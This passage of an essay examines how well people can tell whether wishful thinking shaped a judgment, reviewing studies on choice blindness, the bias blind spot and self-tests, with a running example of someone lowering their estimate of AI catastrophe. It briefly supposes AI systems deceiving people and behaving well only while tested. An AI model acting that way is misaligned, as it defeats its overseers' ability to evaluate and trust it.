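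People who missed a swap could usually explain their choice without trouble. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as blonde hair when they had picked the dark-haired woman. So they were probably not all recalling their reasons for the original choice.

Johansson and colleagues had expected explanations of swapped choices to be very different from explanations of real ones. They compared 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 of real choices, first by counting words that indicate emotion, detail or certainty, and then with software that maps the overall meaning of a text. They found a few small differences, none of which would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for the number of comparisons. The same methods found clear differences between men's and women's explanations, so they could detect at least some differences.

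Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there isn't one, but for now the confidence and detail of an explanation seem to be weak evidence that it is true. Someone who settled on 15% mostly out of a wish for relief could look at the number, see what is attractive about it, and describe that as fluently as someone the essays had persuaded.

Choice blindness shows that people can give a convincing reason they never had, but it doesn't show that their ordinary explanations are false or how often this happens in daily life. Participants whose photographs weren't swapped may have known exactly why they preferred a face. People also care much less about a four-second choice between strangers' faces than about the future of humanity, and someone who has worried about AI for months has had far more time to form and remember reasons.

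### Choices that people can explain

The most impressive evidence for self-knowledge comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers thought that older studies had misjudged people by assuming that everyone weighs all the considerations and adds them together, when many people take shortcuts. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or, in another study, between two films. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. Afterwards, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute and which shortcuts they had used.

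The researchers then worked out what participants had actually done. In the standard model, the value of a home is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is the home's score on one attribute and each w is the weight that the person gives to that attribute. With 100 choices from one person, a computer can find the weights that best predict them. If someone repeatedly gives up space to live on a quiet street, they must be giving traffic a lot of weight, whatever they say. Morris and colleagues also fitted models with shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute or treating every attribute that counts as equally important. Only 40% of participants used the standard model.

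For each participant, the researchers calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. It averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. The averages fell only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 when the researchers excluded people who had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Between 35% and 47% of participants also identified their exact combination of shortcuts, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. Their predictions averaged 0.44, and the highest, made by three of them, was 0.80.

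Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a person's report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. Morris and colleagues set a harder version of this test by showing each outsider all of one participant's choices and paying the outsiders, but not the participants, for accuracy. The outsiders' average correlation was still lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Participants could have had an advantage other than introspection, such as already knowing that they hate small homes. But those with more experience choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which is some evidence against that explanation. People therefore know more than strangers do about the reasons for at least some of their choices.

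Participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the many traits that Morris and colleagues measured, including how insightful people considered themselves, reliably predicted accuracy. So people who feel they know their own minds well can't infer from that feeling that they are accurate.

Comparing people's stated weights with weights inferred from their choices is a much older method, and it has often found less agreement. Nisbett and Wilson discussed a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein, mostly of studies in which clinical psychologists diagnosed patients and stockbrokers assessed stocks. The professionals' stated weights differed substantially from the ones they used, although almost every study found some correspondence. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that even this correspondence arose because the professionals remembered what they had learned in training.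 They recommended asking people for their weights before they made judgments, to see how much the later report added.

*Parental rights or parental wrongs* compared how important parents said seven school attributes were with the weights inferred from their choices of school. The average correlation between the two was only 0.39. If parents had followed their stated weights, about 16% of 2,828 choices would have been different.

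The 0.39 isn't directly comparable with the 0.80 for homes. It measures whether parents who say they care more than other parents about an attribute give it more weight, whereas the 0.80 measures how well each person knows how much weight they give each attribute relative to the others. Two reasonable ways of measuring the same weights often correlate at only 0.40 to 0.70, so some of the parents' apparent ignorance may be measurement error. The other 84% of choices would have been the same.

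### One change of mind about AI

A change of mind about AI is probably harder to explain than a choice between homes. The homes came with a list of attributes, and the researchers told participants beforehand to pay attention to how they chose. Participants reported on their choices right after making them and had little reason to prefer one answer to another. The person in the case read essays over several weeks, wasn't studying their own reasoning, and would much rather hear that an argument changed their mind than that fear did.

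The delay matters because people forget what influenced them and fill the gaps with plausible influences. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped over time. People can even lose track of whether they changed their mind. *To Know Thyself, Turn to Science*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which a speech shifted listeners' attitudes, but the listeners felt their views had stayed the same.

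Nisbett and Wilson also expected people to overlook the influence of things that didn't happen. In the running case, the person never looked up the replies to the essays. If they had, they might have stopped at 27%, but they are unlikely to give "I didn't read the replies" as a reason for changing their mind.

Researchers could check the reports about homes because 100 choices were enough to estimate the weights. A single fall in someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, from 40% to 15%, fits any set of weights that together divide the odds by 3.8, so nobody could fit a model to it and check whether argument X had really mattered most to that person.

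Morris and colleagues also asked only about attributes that participants could see and compare. They note that subtle visual cues can influence such choices too, and suggest testing whether people can report that influence. Such a test would be closer to the stockings experiment, where the cause was something people weren't considering. The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile if people are fairly good at reporting what they deliberately weighed and poor at noticing what else affected their choices.

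The person at 15% deliberately weighed the essays. If the wish for relief affected them, it may have made each argument seem stronger. Suppose the essays contain three arguments against catastrophe, with likelihood ratios of 1.4, 1.2 and 1.07 for a reader who has no stake in the answer. These multiply to 1.8. The person treats them as 2.15, 1.51 and 1.17, which multiply to 3.8. If asked how much weight they gave each argument, they could answer perfectly, and they would be right that the first mattered most. They would score as high on self-knowledge as anyone in the study of homes, but they still wouldn't know that a wish had inflated all three ratios.

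A person's statement that they changed their mind because of argument X is reasonable evidence that X played a part, especially if they noticed its effect when they first read it. It is much weaker evidence that X deserved the weight they gave it, which they need to know to choose between estimates of 15% and 27%.

### Unattended or inaccessible

People may miss influences on their judgment because the mind cannot observe them, or because they weren't paying attention. Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, argues that inattention could explain much more than psychologists usually assume. The title refers to an experiment in which people concentrating on a task failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene, though they could easily have seen it if they had been attending to it. Morris suggests that people miss some mental events in the same way, and calls this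 internal inattentional blindness.

For example, people often judge how common homicide is by how easily examples come to mind. Most don't realise they are doing this, but Morris thinks they might be able to notice themselves searching for examples and finding it easy. They almost certainly couldn't observe how memory retrieves each example. His hypothesis is about the larger steps in a process, and noticing those might be enough for the person in the case. That person would only need to notice that an argument was appealing before they had checked it, or that they felt reluctant to open a reply.

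Morris acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that people can learn to notice thoughts they previously missed. Many therapists and meditation teachers assume they can, and their clients often report success, but those reports could also be confabulations. A few experiments are more encouraging. After researchers directed people's attention to their automatic attitudes towards social groups, those who had shown little awareness of these attitudes could predict their results on a test of them. In other work, people showed less choice blindness after an interviewer helped them describe their experience in detail and keep to what they had actually noticed. However, the attention or coaching may have improved people's inferences about themselves without helping them observe anything new.

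If the hypothesis is right, people would still need practice. An interviewer can take half an hour to help someone describe a single moment, because beginners tend to slip into justifying what happened. The events are also brief, and people have to attend to them while doing something else, such as reading an essay, which leaves less attention for the essay.

Morris adds that people may glimpse an upsetting process and quickly look away. This resembles Herd's account, in which brief discomfort steers attention away from unwelcome thoughts. If Morris is right, people might notice that discomfort when it happens, even if they find little by introspecting afterwards. Training would then help more with the next essay than with last month's revision, since people may not remember what they didn't attend to.

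Morris says that to test whether such training works, researchers would have to compare people's reports with an objective measure of the process and show that any improvement didn't come from better guessing. Qiao's experiment with urns could provide that measure for the influence of wishes, because it estimates how far a payment moved a person's answers. Researchers could train half the participants to attend to their own reasoning, then ask everyone how much the payment had influenced them. Participants who had only learned that payments bias people would all give similar estimates. To give more accurate ones, they would have to know whether their own answers had moved by half a point or by eight.

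## How well people judge whether they are biased

The person at 15% might stop trying to work out which argument changed their mind and just ask whether they were biased. Most people who ask this about themselves conclude that they were not, or that they were less biased than others would have been. Psychologists use the term "bias blind spot" for the tendency to rate oneself as less biased than other people. Researchers can easily reproduce it but disagree about its cause, and it reveals less about any one person than its name suggests.

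### Rating oneself and other people

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a 9-point scale, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.3 on average and that of the average American at 6.8. Stanford students might have a low opinion of the average American, so the next year's class of 30 compared themselves with their classmates. They rated themselves at 5.1 and their classmates at 5.9, a smaller gap that was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases.

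The second class did not claim to be better than their classmates at avoiding procrastination, fear of public speaking or unrealistic deadlines. Pronin and colleagues suggest that people easily notice these faults, since they know when they are putting something off and find out when they miss a deadline, whereas a biased judgment feels like any other judgment. Consistent with this, 76 travellers surveyed at San Francisco airport claimed to be less susceptible than others only to biases that a separate group of raters said people rarely notice in themselves. But most of these biases were also among the more embarrassing ones, so vanity could explain much of the result.

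In another study, 91 students compared themselves with the average Stanford student on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 of them rated themselves better than average. After reading that most people do this, they said how an objective measure would rate them. Only 24% of the 79 thought it would rate them less favourably than they had rated themselves, while 63% thought their ratings were accurate and 13% thought they had been too modest.

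The last experiment used 20 pairs of students, who took an invented test of social intelligence. The researchers randomly chose one student in each pair to be told they had scored well, and told the other they had scored badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the good score considered the test more valid. After reading about this tendency, the students in those pairs rated how much the scores had influenced their own and their partner's evaluations of the test, on a 7-point scale. They gave their partner 4.3 and themselves 3.6. Nearly all of the difference came from the students with good scores, who gave their partners 5.0 and themselves 3.7. They apparently found it easier to see why someone with a bad score would criticise the test than why they themselves had liked it.

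These samples were small, but Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated the survey of classmates with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. Participants rated themselves as less biased than others by 1.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.33), compared with 0.86 in the original. Unlike the original, the replication also found a gap of 0.34 for procrastination and the other two shortcomings. People therefore seem to flatter themselves even about faults they can easily see, though less than about biases.

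Chandrashekar and colleagues also repeated the trait study. After reading about the tendency to rate oneself as better than average, 21% of 43 students in Hong Kong and 18% of 621 Americans thought they had rated themselves too favourably. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 24% at Stanford because they include people who had not rated themselves above average and may have had no bias to admit.

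### Judging by thoughts and judging by behaviour

Pronin's main explanation is that people judge whether others are biased by looking at their behaviour, but judge themselves by introspection. They trust their own introspection as evidence about themselves more than it deserves, and more than they trust other people's. Pronin calls this mistake the introspection illusion.

Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, studied this with the same invented test, but this time they told everyone who took it that they had done badly. The test-takers thought aloud about whether the test was valid, then rated its validity and their own bias. Observers saw each test-taker's score and rating, and half of them also heard the recorded thoughts.

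Pronin (2009), in *The Introspection Illusion*, reports that observers saw more bias in test-takers who were harsher about the test, with a correlation of 0.48. Harshness correlated at only 0.17 with the test-takers' own ratings of their bias, which was not statistically significant. In a similar study of people who rated their own traits, the correlations were 0.34 for observers and 0.09 for the people themselves. Hearing the recorded thoughts of the people they were judging did not change how much bias observers saw, although most who heard the thoughts believed they were genuine.

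The studies were small. With only 27 test-takers, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the test-takers may have paid some attention to their own behaviour. The observers may also have been wrong. The test really was worthless as a measure of social intelligence, and someone who said so after a bad score might have said the same after a good one. Similarly, an observer who sees someone's estimate of catastrophe fall by 25 points during a bad month can't be sure that it wouldn't have fallen anyway.

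Pronin and Kugler also found that people define bias differently in themselves than in others. They asked students what it would mean to be biased at a roulette table after the ball had landed on red four times in a row. When the question was about themselves, 68% chose a description of a thought, such as thinking that black was due. When it was about someone called Linda, only 42% did, and the rest chose a description of an action, such as placing a large bet on black. If bias is defined by thoughts, someone who never thought "I want this to be true" while reading the essays would have no bias to report.

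#### Forecasts that people have just made

*Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot* (Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross, 2005) came closer to the running case because it dealt with wishful thinking in forecasts. In the first study, 99 Cornell students judged predictions about six events, including getting lung cancer, owning a home and living past 80. Some judged predictions they had just made about their own future, and some judged another student's. The others judged the predictions that they, or the average student, might make if asked. Everyone marked on a line how much a wish to see good events as likely and bad ones as unlikely, as opposed to a wish to be honest, would have affected the predictions.

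The students saw the least wishful thinking in the predictions they had just made, and more when they considered what they might predict in general. The further someone else's predictions were from what people expected a typical student to say, the more wishful thinking the students suspected (a correlation of 0.45). There was almost no such relationship when they judged their own predictions (−0.01).

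A frightened reader could therefore agree that fear affects how people, including themselves, think about AI, but make an exception for the 15%. They remember weighing the essays, which makes the exception feel justified. The study doesn't show that the exception would be wrong, because nobody measured how wishful each student's predictions were.

#### Feelings as a sign of bias

People sometimes treat a feeling as a sign that they are biased. In an experiment that Pronin describes in her chapter, students at a selective American university read about a plan to reduce the admission scores of applicants from the Northeast by 20%. The researchers printed the materials on purple paper and told some students that others had found the colour annoying. Students from the Northeast found the plan irritating. Those who had been told about the colour blamed the paper for their irritation and rated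 themselves as less biased than the other Northeasterners, who took their irritation as a sign of bias.

The students' irritation was also a poor guide to whether coming from the Northeast had affected their opinion of the plan. Ninety-one percent of the students opposed it, and Northeasterners opposed it no more often than anyone else. Relief at a lower estimate of AI risk can mislead people in the same way.

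### What feeling unbiased is worth

The more often people notice when a wish influences them, the more noticing nothing counts as evidence that no wish did. Pronin's chapter gives some idea of how often they notice. Among people thinking aloud, only 3 of the 27 who took the test and 1 of the 32 who rated their own traits showed any awareness that they might be biased.

Suppose that half of all frightened readers let the wish for relief influence their estimate, that 3 in 27 of those readers notice it, and that none of the other readers feel biased. A frightened reader who introspects and finds no bias should then lower the probability that the wish influenced them from 50% to about 47%. If half of the influenced readers noticed, the probability would fall to 33%. Feeling unbiased is therefore some evidence of being unbiased, and it is stronger evidence when people notice their biases more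 often. The figure of 3 in 27 is probably too low, because the test-takers were talking about the test and nobody had yet asked them about bias.

Introspection can also turn up misleading evidence of objectivity. The person in the case may clearly remember wanting to get the answer right, and probably did want to. But in most of the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, trying harder didn't reduce wishful thinking.

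### Rival explanations of the blind spot

*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) used two online experiments with 1,057 people to test three possible explanations for the blind spot. Participants showed it for all 18 biases, rating other people as more prone to bias than themselves by an average of about half a point on a 7-point scale.

Mandel and colleagues rejected the explanation that people with a large blind spot really are less biased than others. In their second experiment, they compared the ratings for six biases with participants' performance on tasks that measure those biases. A larger blind spot went with less actual bias only for the halo effect, the tendency to judge attractive people too favourably. The other five biases showed no detectable relationship.

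Mandel and colleagues were less certain about the role of introspection. They report that Pronin and Kugler had found that people relied mainly on introspection when rating themselves and on how people generally behave when rating others. In the new experiment, participants said they relied more on general behaviour than on introspection in both cases, though the difference was somewhat smaller when they rated themselves, as the introspection account would predict. People who reported a larger shift towards introspection when rating themselves also tended to have a larger blind spot, but the correlation was only 0.11, which explains about 1% of the variation between people.

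This result weakens the introspection account, but less than it appears to. The 1% figure concerns why some people have larger blind spots than others. If nearly everyone trusted their introspection too much, and to about the same degree, that could explain why people on average see less bias in themselves while explaining almost none of the variation between them. The measure also asked participants how they had arrived at their ratings, and people's ability to report that accurately is part of what is in dispute. The studies that compared test-takers with observers avoided this problem because the researchers could see which behaviour each group's ratings followed.

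Mandel and colleagues found most support for a simpler explanation. In a typical study, researchers tell participants that people show some bias, then ask whether the average person shows it. Participants may say yes because they have just learned that it is true. This information is much weaker evidence about any particular individual, so they feel freer to rate themselves low.

If this is right, people's ratings of others should vary less than their ratings of themselves and should be above the midpoint of the scale more often. Both predictions held. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated others above the midpoint on average, and 50% rated themselves above it. In the second, the figures were 78% and 62%. Mandel and colleagues also note that the students in the first Stanford survey rated one of their parents about the same as themselves, so the blind spot may not appear when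 people think about someone they know well.

However, other explanations lead to the same predictions. People's ratings of themselves would vary more than their ratings of the average person anyway, because people differ from one another but have roughly the same idea of the average person. Rating others as more biased than oneself is also the definition of a bias blind spot. A better test would vary what participants learn about the biases beforehand, which Mandel and colleagues did not do. Their explanation also doesn't obviously account for the smaller gap that Chandrashekar and colleagues found for procrastination and similar faults.

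These surveys are weak evidence about how well people can detect a particular bias. The experiments by Pronin and Kugler and by Ehrlinger and colleagues are more useful because they concerned a judgment that someone had just made, but they were also smaller. Another result from Pronin and Kugler suggests that trust in introspection contributes to the blind spot. They had some students read an article about how often people are unaware of what influences them. These students then rated themselves as no less biased than their classmates, while students who had read an unrelated article rated themselves as less biased. However, the article may have made the students more modest without helping them recognise their biases.

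### Intelligence, advice and the individual

In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) developed a questionnaire to measure how large a person's blind spot is. They started with 27 descriptions of biases and kept the 14 that worked best together. A person's score is the average difference between how biased they think other people are and how biased they think they are. Some people consistently score higher than others, and Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that the score measures something distinct from intelligence, decision-making ability and self-esteem.

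In both of Mandel and colleagues' experiments, people who did better on a short reasoning test had slightly larger blind spots, with a correlation of 0.20, so intelligence doesn't seem to make people more modest about their own objectivity. It isn't clear why the better reasoners had larger blind spots. In the first experiment they rated themselves as less biased, and in the second they rated other people as more biased.

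The blind spot may matter more for what people do after forming an opinion. Scopelliti and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a measure of the blind spot gave less weight to other people's advice and benefited less from training against a different bias. They suggest that people who think others see the world less objectively than they do have less reason to listen to them. If the person at 15% is like this, they could dismiss a friend who thinks the estimate is too low by assuming the friend is still driven by fear.

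People on average rate themselves as less biased than others, but this doesn't show that any particular person is wrong about themselves. If 80 people in a group of 100 say they are less biased than the typical member, and only 50 of the 100 are, at least 30 of the 80 must be wrong, but up to 50 could be right. The gap in ratings also may not come entirely from people underestimating their own bias, since Ehrlinger and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes overestimate bias in others.

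In the running case, comparing the person at 15% with other people also doesn't show whether their estimate is biased. They could be less biased than nine out of ten readers and still have let a wish lower their estimate by twelve points, or they could be more biased than most people in general and have read these particular essays fairly.

### Reports about one task at a time

A more direct way to test self-knowledge is to induce a bias, measure how much it influenced each person, and then ask them about it. *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* (Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract, describes two studies that did this with 727 people and 11 well-known biases. Participants completed a series of tasks, each of which induced one bias, and said whether and how they thought each bias had influenced them. The correlation between reported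 and actual influence was between 0.3 and 0.45. Many participants were almost perfectly aware of their biases, but others were much less aware.

These results count against the idea that biases are always hidden from the people who have them. To get a rough sense of what such correlations are worth, imagine dividing people into two halves twice, first by how much a bias influenced them and then by how much they say it did. If the two quantities follow a bivariate normal distribution (the standard bell curve extended to two related quantities), then the share of people who land in the same half both times is

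share = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. This gives 60% for a correlation of 0.3 and 65% for 0.45, compared with 50% for guessing. The calculation is only an illustration and doesn't come from the abstract. On these figures, someone who reports less influence than most people would still have a 35 to 40% chance of having been influenced more than most.

Participants may have been more aware of their biases than these percentages imply, because it is hard to measure how much a bias influenced one individual, and errors in that measurement lower the measured correlation. But if the correlations pool different biases, participants could have done fairly well by knowing which biases are generally strong, without knowing anything about themselves in particular.

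The correlations are also compatible with a bias blind spot. If a wish lowered three people's estimates by 2, 6 and 12 points, and they reported effects of 0, 2 and 5 points, the reported and actual effects would correlate perfectly even though all three people underestimated the effect. People may have a reasonable sense of whether a bias influenced them more or less than usual and still underestimate how much correction their judgment needs.

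The findings also may not apply to motivated reasoning. The only biases named in the abstract are anchoring, the halo effect and the decoy effect. In anchoring, people's estimates shift towards an irrelevant number they have just seen. In the decoy effect, adding an inferior option makes a similar but better option more attractive. These influences aren't wishes, and most people lose little by admitting that a random number affected them. But someone who admits that a wish for relief lowered their estimate from 27% to 15% loses some of that relief. People may be less accurate about the influence of their wishes, though the abstract doesn't report whether they are.

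### Biases that people approve of

In her account of motivated reasoning, Kunda assumes that people would rather not be biased. But some people think they morally ought to hold certain beliefs, and they may have less reason to hide their bias.

In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) call a belief biased if it depends partly on something other than accuracy, such as the good that comes from holding it. In their first two studies, they asked 122 and 225 American adults about factual claims, such as that God exists, that people have free will and that people ultimately get what they deserve. Participants said how confident they were in each claim, how much evidence they had for it and how morally good it was to believe it. They felt more justified in a belief when they considered it morally good to hold, even after the researchers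 accounted for how much evidence participants thought they had.

In three further studies, Cusimano and Lombrozo gave people moral reasons to favour a conclusion, such as that the alternative would be disrespectful or risky to believe. Participants reported more moral bias when they had actually shown it. They also approved of the bias, and they didn't show the usual blind spot of seeing more bias in other people than in themselves. In one study, participants also approved of testing a hypothesis in a biased way.

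Cusimano and Lombrozo expected the moral benefits of a belief to differ from merely practical ones, such as feeling better. People generally deny that they engage in wishful thinking and would probably consider it a bad reason for a belief. They find it harder to say that they believe something because it comforts them than because they owe it to someone.

The wish for relief in the running case looks like a practical motive, but a frightened person could come to see it as a moral one. They might think hope is a duty because people who expect disaster despair and stop working to prevent it. If Cusimano and Lombrozo's findings extend to this belief, which is conjecture, the person might freely admit that they lean towards a lower estimate of the risk and be proud of it. They would then recognize through introspection a motive that people usually miss, but see no reason to correct for it.

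Such an admission could still be incomplete. The person might say that the essays justified 20% and that they chose to believe 15% for the sake of hope. They would then have recognised the bias in five of the twelve points but would still believe that evidence justified the other seven. They might also be wrong about their motive, if the duty to hope came to mind only because they wanted relief.

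Moral concerns could just as easily raise an estimate. Someone might think it irresponsible to call a danger unlikely when other people could die if that judgment is wrong, and therefore demand much better evidence for 15% than for 40%. A person can also accept that hope is a duty without choosing the lower number. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 27% believes it will probably be avoided, and has at least as much reason to help prevent it as someone who says 15%.

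## Questions to ask oneself, and what the answers are worth

Someone who asks whether they were biased can answer from their general opinion of themselves. A narrower question about what they felt, read and did may be harder to get wrong. A first-person test is a question or exercise that a person uses to check their own reasoning without outside records or judges. The five tests below follow the order in which a revision usually happens. Each is a rough substitute for knowing how far the same evidence would have changed the person's view if they had not wanted relief.

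### Did I feel better before I had checked the argument?

Suppose the person in the case was most impressed by the argument about AI companies noticing dangerous behaviour in weak systems. They may remember feeling calmer while still reading the essay, and only later asking whether the claim was true. If so, checking the claim didn't cause the relief, and it may not have produced the new estimate either.

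Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Bottom Line*, uses a story about two sealed boxes, one containing a diamond, to explain why it matters whether the conclusion or the evidence comes first. The owner of box B hires a "clever arguer", who writes at the bottom of a page that the diamond is in box B, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B. A curious inquirer instead lists the signs on both boxes and works out a probability from them. The two pages may look alike, but the arguer's conclusion depended only on which owner paid more, and nothing written above it can make it more likely to be true. Yudkowsky also describes a driver with squealing brakes who looks for reasons why the car might not need fixing. The driver's real rule is never to repair anything expensive, and their safety depends on whether that is a good rule.

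The blogger dkl9 (2023) replies in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that it is hard to argue convincingly for many false claims, so a convincing argument is still some evidence. Suppose that someone determined to believe the risk is low could find a convincing case 90% of the time if AI is safe and 60% of the time if it isn't. Finding one would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of safety, enough to lower the estimated probability that AI is unsafe from 40% to 31%. So the essays could still be some evidence even if the person had decided to believe them before checking.

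Honest readers can also feel relief before checking an argument. A frightened reader may feel better as soon as they read in an essay's title that AI won't kill everyone, whether or not they go on to check the reasoning. It is more useful to ask whether checking could still have changed their risk estimate. If they found a serious hole in the argument and kept their estimate at 15% anyway, the checking probably had little effect on it.

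Memory makes this test easy to pass. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, warns that people remember very clearly that they tried to be fair, and take the feeling of having tried hard as a sign that they succeeded. Weeks later, the person at 15% will probably remember the evening they spent checking the argument better than a moment of relief on page two, so they would do better to ask the question while reading.

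Introspection sometimes reveals a motive. Ballantyne repeats an example from Ehrlinger and colleagues, in which a parent umpiring a children's baseball game notices how hard it is to call their own child out. But the umpire still doesn't know whether the call was right. Similarly, the person in the case might notice that they badly wanted the essay to be true without learning whether this shifted their judgment by two points or twelve.

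### Would I accept this argument if it pointed to higher risk?

LessWrong Wiki's *Motivated skepticism* defines the term as the mistake of being more sceptical of claims that one dislikes or "intuitively" disbelieves than of claims that one likes. This definition is too broad, because a claim that conflicts with good evidence deserves more scrutiny. The test covers only claims whose sole fault is that they are unwelcome.

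*Skepticism Motivated* (Carter and McKenna, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of Rae, who irrationally believes that only French mapmakers are reliable. She ignores good evidence for a claim when she finds it in an Italian's work, then accepts the same evidence when she finds it in a Frenchman's. The paper also describes a 1987 study by Kunda, in which participants read an article saying that caffeine caused serious health problems in women but not in men. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little.

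To apply the test, the person keeps the reasoning and reverses the conclusion. The reassuring essay assumed that dangerous behaviour would show up in weak systems first. An alarming essay might argue that researchers have caught weak systems deceiving people, so strong systems will be dangerous. Both arguments treat weak systems as a guide to strong ones. If the person's first response to the alarming version is that strong systems could be completely different, they should make the same objection to the reassuring one.

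This test has the advantage of requiring a new judgment instead of a report about an old one. However, the person can skip that judgment and just say they would accept the argument. They can also look for a difference between the two versions. There may be a real one, since a company that has seen a problem can try to fix it, which makes the reassuring version somewhat stronger. But the wish for relief can also influence the person's judgment of how much stronger it is.

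Counting objections may be harder to fake. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* reports that in Taber and Lodge's experiment, the participants with the strongest beliefs and most knowledge had, on average, more than six hostile thoughts about an argument against their side and about half a hostile thought about an argument for it. Those with weaker beliefs and less knowledge were more even-handed, but their thoughts still favoured their side by about three to one. If the person at 15% can quickly think of seven problems with an alarming essay and only one with a reassuring essay of similar quality, they have probably read the two differently, though this could be because they know more about one subject than the other.

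### Did I stop reading once I felt better?

This question is mostly about behaviour, so answering it depends less on introspection. The person in the case, who never looked up the replies, has to answer yes. People can also do the opposite and keep reading until they find something comforting.

Everyone stops reading eventually, often because they think they have an answer. Someone who had fairly lowered their estimate of AI risk from 40% to 27% would probably also have stopped when they felt better, so stopping then doesn't by itself show motivated reasoning. Comparing how they read then with how they read at 40% is more informative. If they used to look up the replies to every alarming essay but looked up none of the replies to the reassuring ones, the difference needs explaining.

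Stopping early doesn't necessarily make an estimate too low. A reader who gives every essay the right weight can stop whenever they like, because they have no reason to expect that the next essay will, on average, move them up rather than down. In symbols,

p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

where p is the estimate now, each q is the chance of a particular result of reading further, and each p on the right is the estimate that the person would have after that result. Suppose the person thinks the replies are equally likely to leave them at 15% or push them up to 27%. Their estimate should already be 21%, before they read a word of the replies.

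They may therefore do better to ask what estimate they expect to hold after reading the replies. If the answer is above 15%, 15% is too low by their own judgment, whether or not a wish produced it. But their wish for relief may also lead them to expect weak replies.

People seem to overestimate how thoroughly they have thought about something. In *Reflection Before Action* (2025), Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues asked 40 people to write about a major decision, such as whether to have children or buy a house. A chatbot encouraged them to give details but otherwise did not intervene. Coders scored each text for breadth (the variety of considerations) and depth (how far the writer developed them). Participants thought their reflections were broader and deeper than the coders' scores indicated. The scoring method is new, and participants may have meant something different by "deeply"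 than the coders did. Even so, a reader who asks whether they have looked into AI risk enough will probably judge themselves too generously.

### If my stated reason were false, would I go back to 40%?

People sometimes have a good reason for a belief but hold it for a different reason. Carter and McKenna adapt an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey in which a juror called Martin hears compelling testimony that a defendant is guilty. Martin believes the defendant is guilty, but because of a prejudice about the defendant's ethnicity. If the testimony were discredited, he would presumably go on believing it. Asking himself whether he would change his mind in that case would reveal the problem, provided he answered honestly.

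Someone who moved from 40% to 15% for several reasons should move only part of the way back if they lose one of them. Suppose they say that the argument about weak systems halved their odds of catastrophe. Losing that argument should double the odds, from about 0.18 to 0.35, which is a probability of 26%. If they expect to stay at 15% without it, the argument probably mattered less than they say. They may immediately think of another reason to stay at 15%, which is fine if it was already part of their thinking but more suspicious if it occurred to them only when they needed it.

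A person can pass this test even when a wish has distorted their judgment of every argument. The person in the case gave the essays too much weight, but could correctly predict that they would go back to 40% if someone refuted every essay. Rae would also pass, since she would give up her claim if the Frenchman's evidence turned out to be wrong. She would fail only if she asked whether she would have accepted the same evidence from an Italian.

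The answer is also a prediction about how one would behave, and most people like to think they would behave reasonably. In the choice-blindness experiments, participants gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. If asked whether those reasons mattered, many might have sincerely said yes.

### What is the best case that I am wrong?

This exercise is a version of what psychologists call considering the opposite. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their beliefs. If so, prompting people to consider those possibilities should reduce bias. Lord and colleagues tested this idea in two experiments with 150 participants, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality.

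Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested the technique on numerical estimates. In a real-world setting, they asked experts to list arguments against an anchor, a figure that would otherwise pull their estimates towards it, and this reduced the anchor's effect. Someone who has settled on 15% might similarly reduce that figure's influence on their thinking by listing reasons why it could be wrong. But the experts had no obvious reason to want the anchor to be right, so the result doesn't show that the technique works when people want a particular answer to be true.

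The exercise at least gives people something specific to do, unlike the instruction to be objective that Taber and Lodge gave their participants.

Considering the opposite can also backfire. Ballantyne quotes a warning from Schwarz and colleagues (2007) that the more people try to do it, the more they often convince themselves that they were right all along. One plausible explanation is that people find it hard to think of good objections and take the difficulty as a sign that there aren't many. If so, it would be better to look for two or three strong objections than for ten.

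Herd thinks people sometimes remember the most irritating arguments against their position rather than the best ones, so they rehearse a weak version of the other side. He adds that when people encounter new evidence, they may go back over their favourite old arguments and count them a second time.

In the running case, two reasonable objections are that a system might behave well only while a company is testing it, and that a company racing its competitors might not stop to fix a problem. The person who thinks of these objections still has to decide how much they matter. If the two together should multiply the odds of catastrophe by 2.1, the estimate should rise from 15% to 27%. If the person wants to stay comfortable and multiplies the odds by only 1.2, the estimate will rise to about 17%, and the person will feel that they have considered the other side.

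### Practice with feedback

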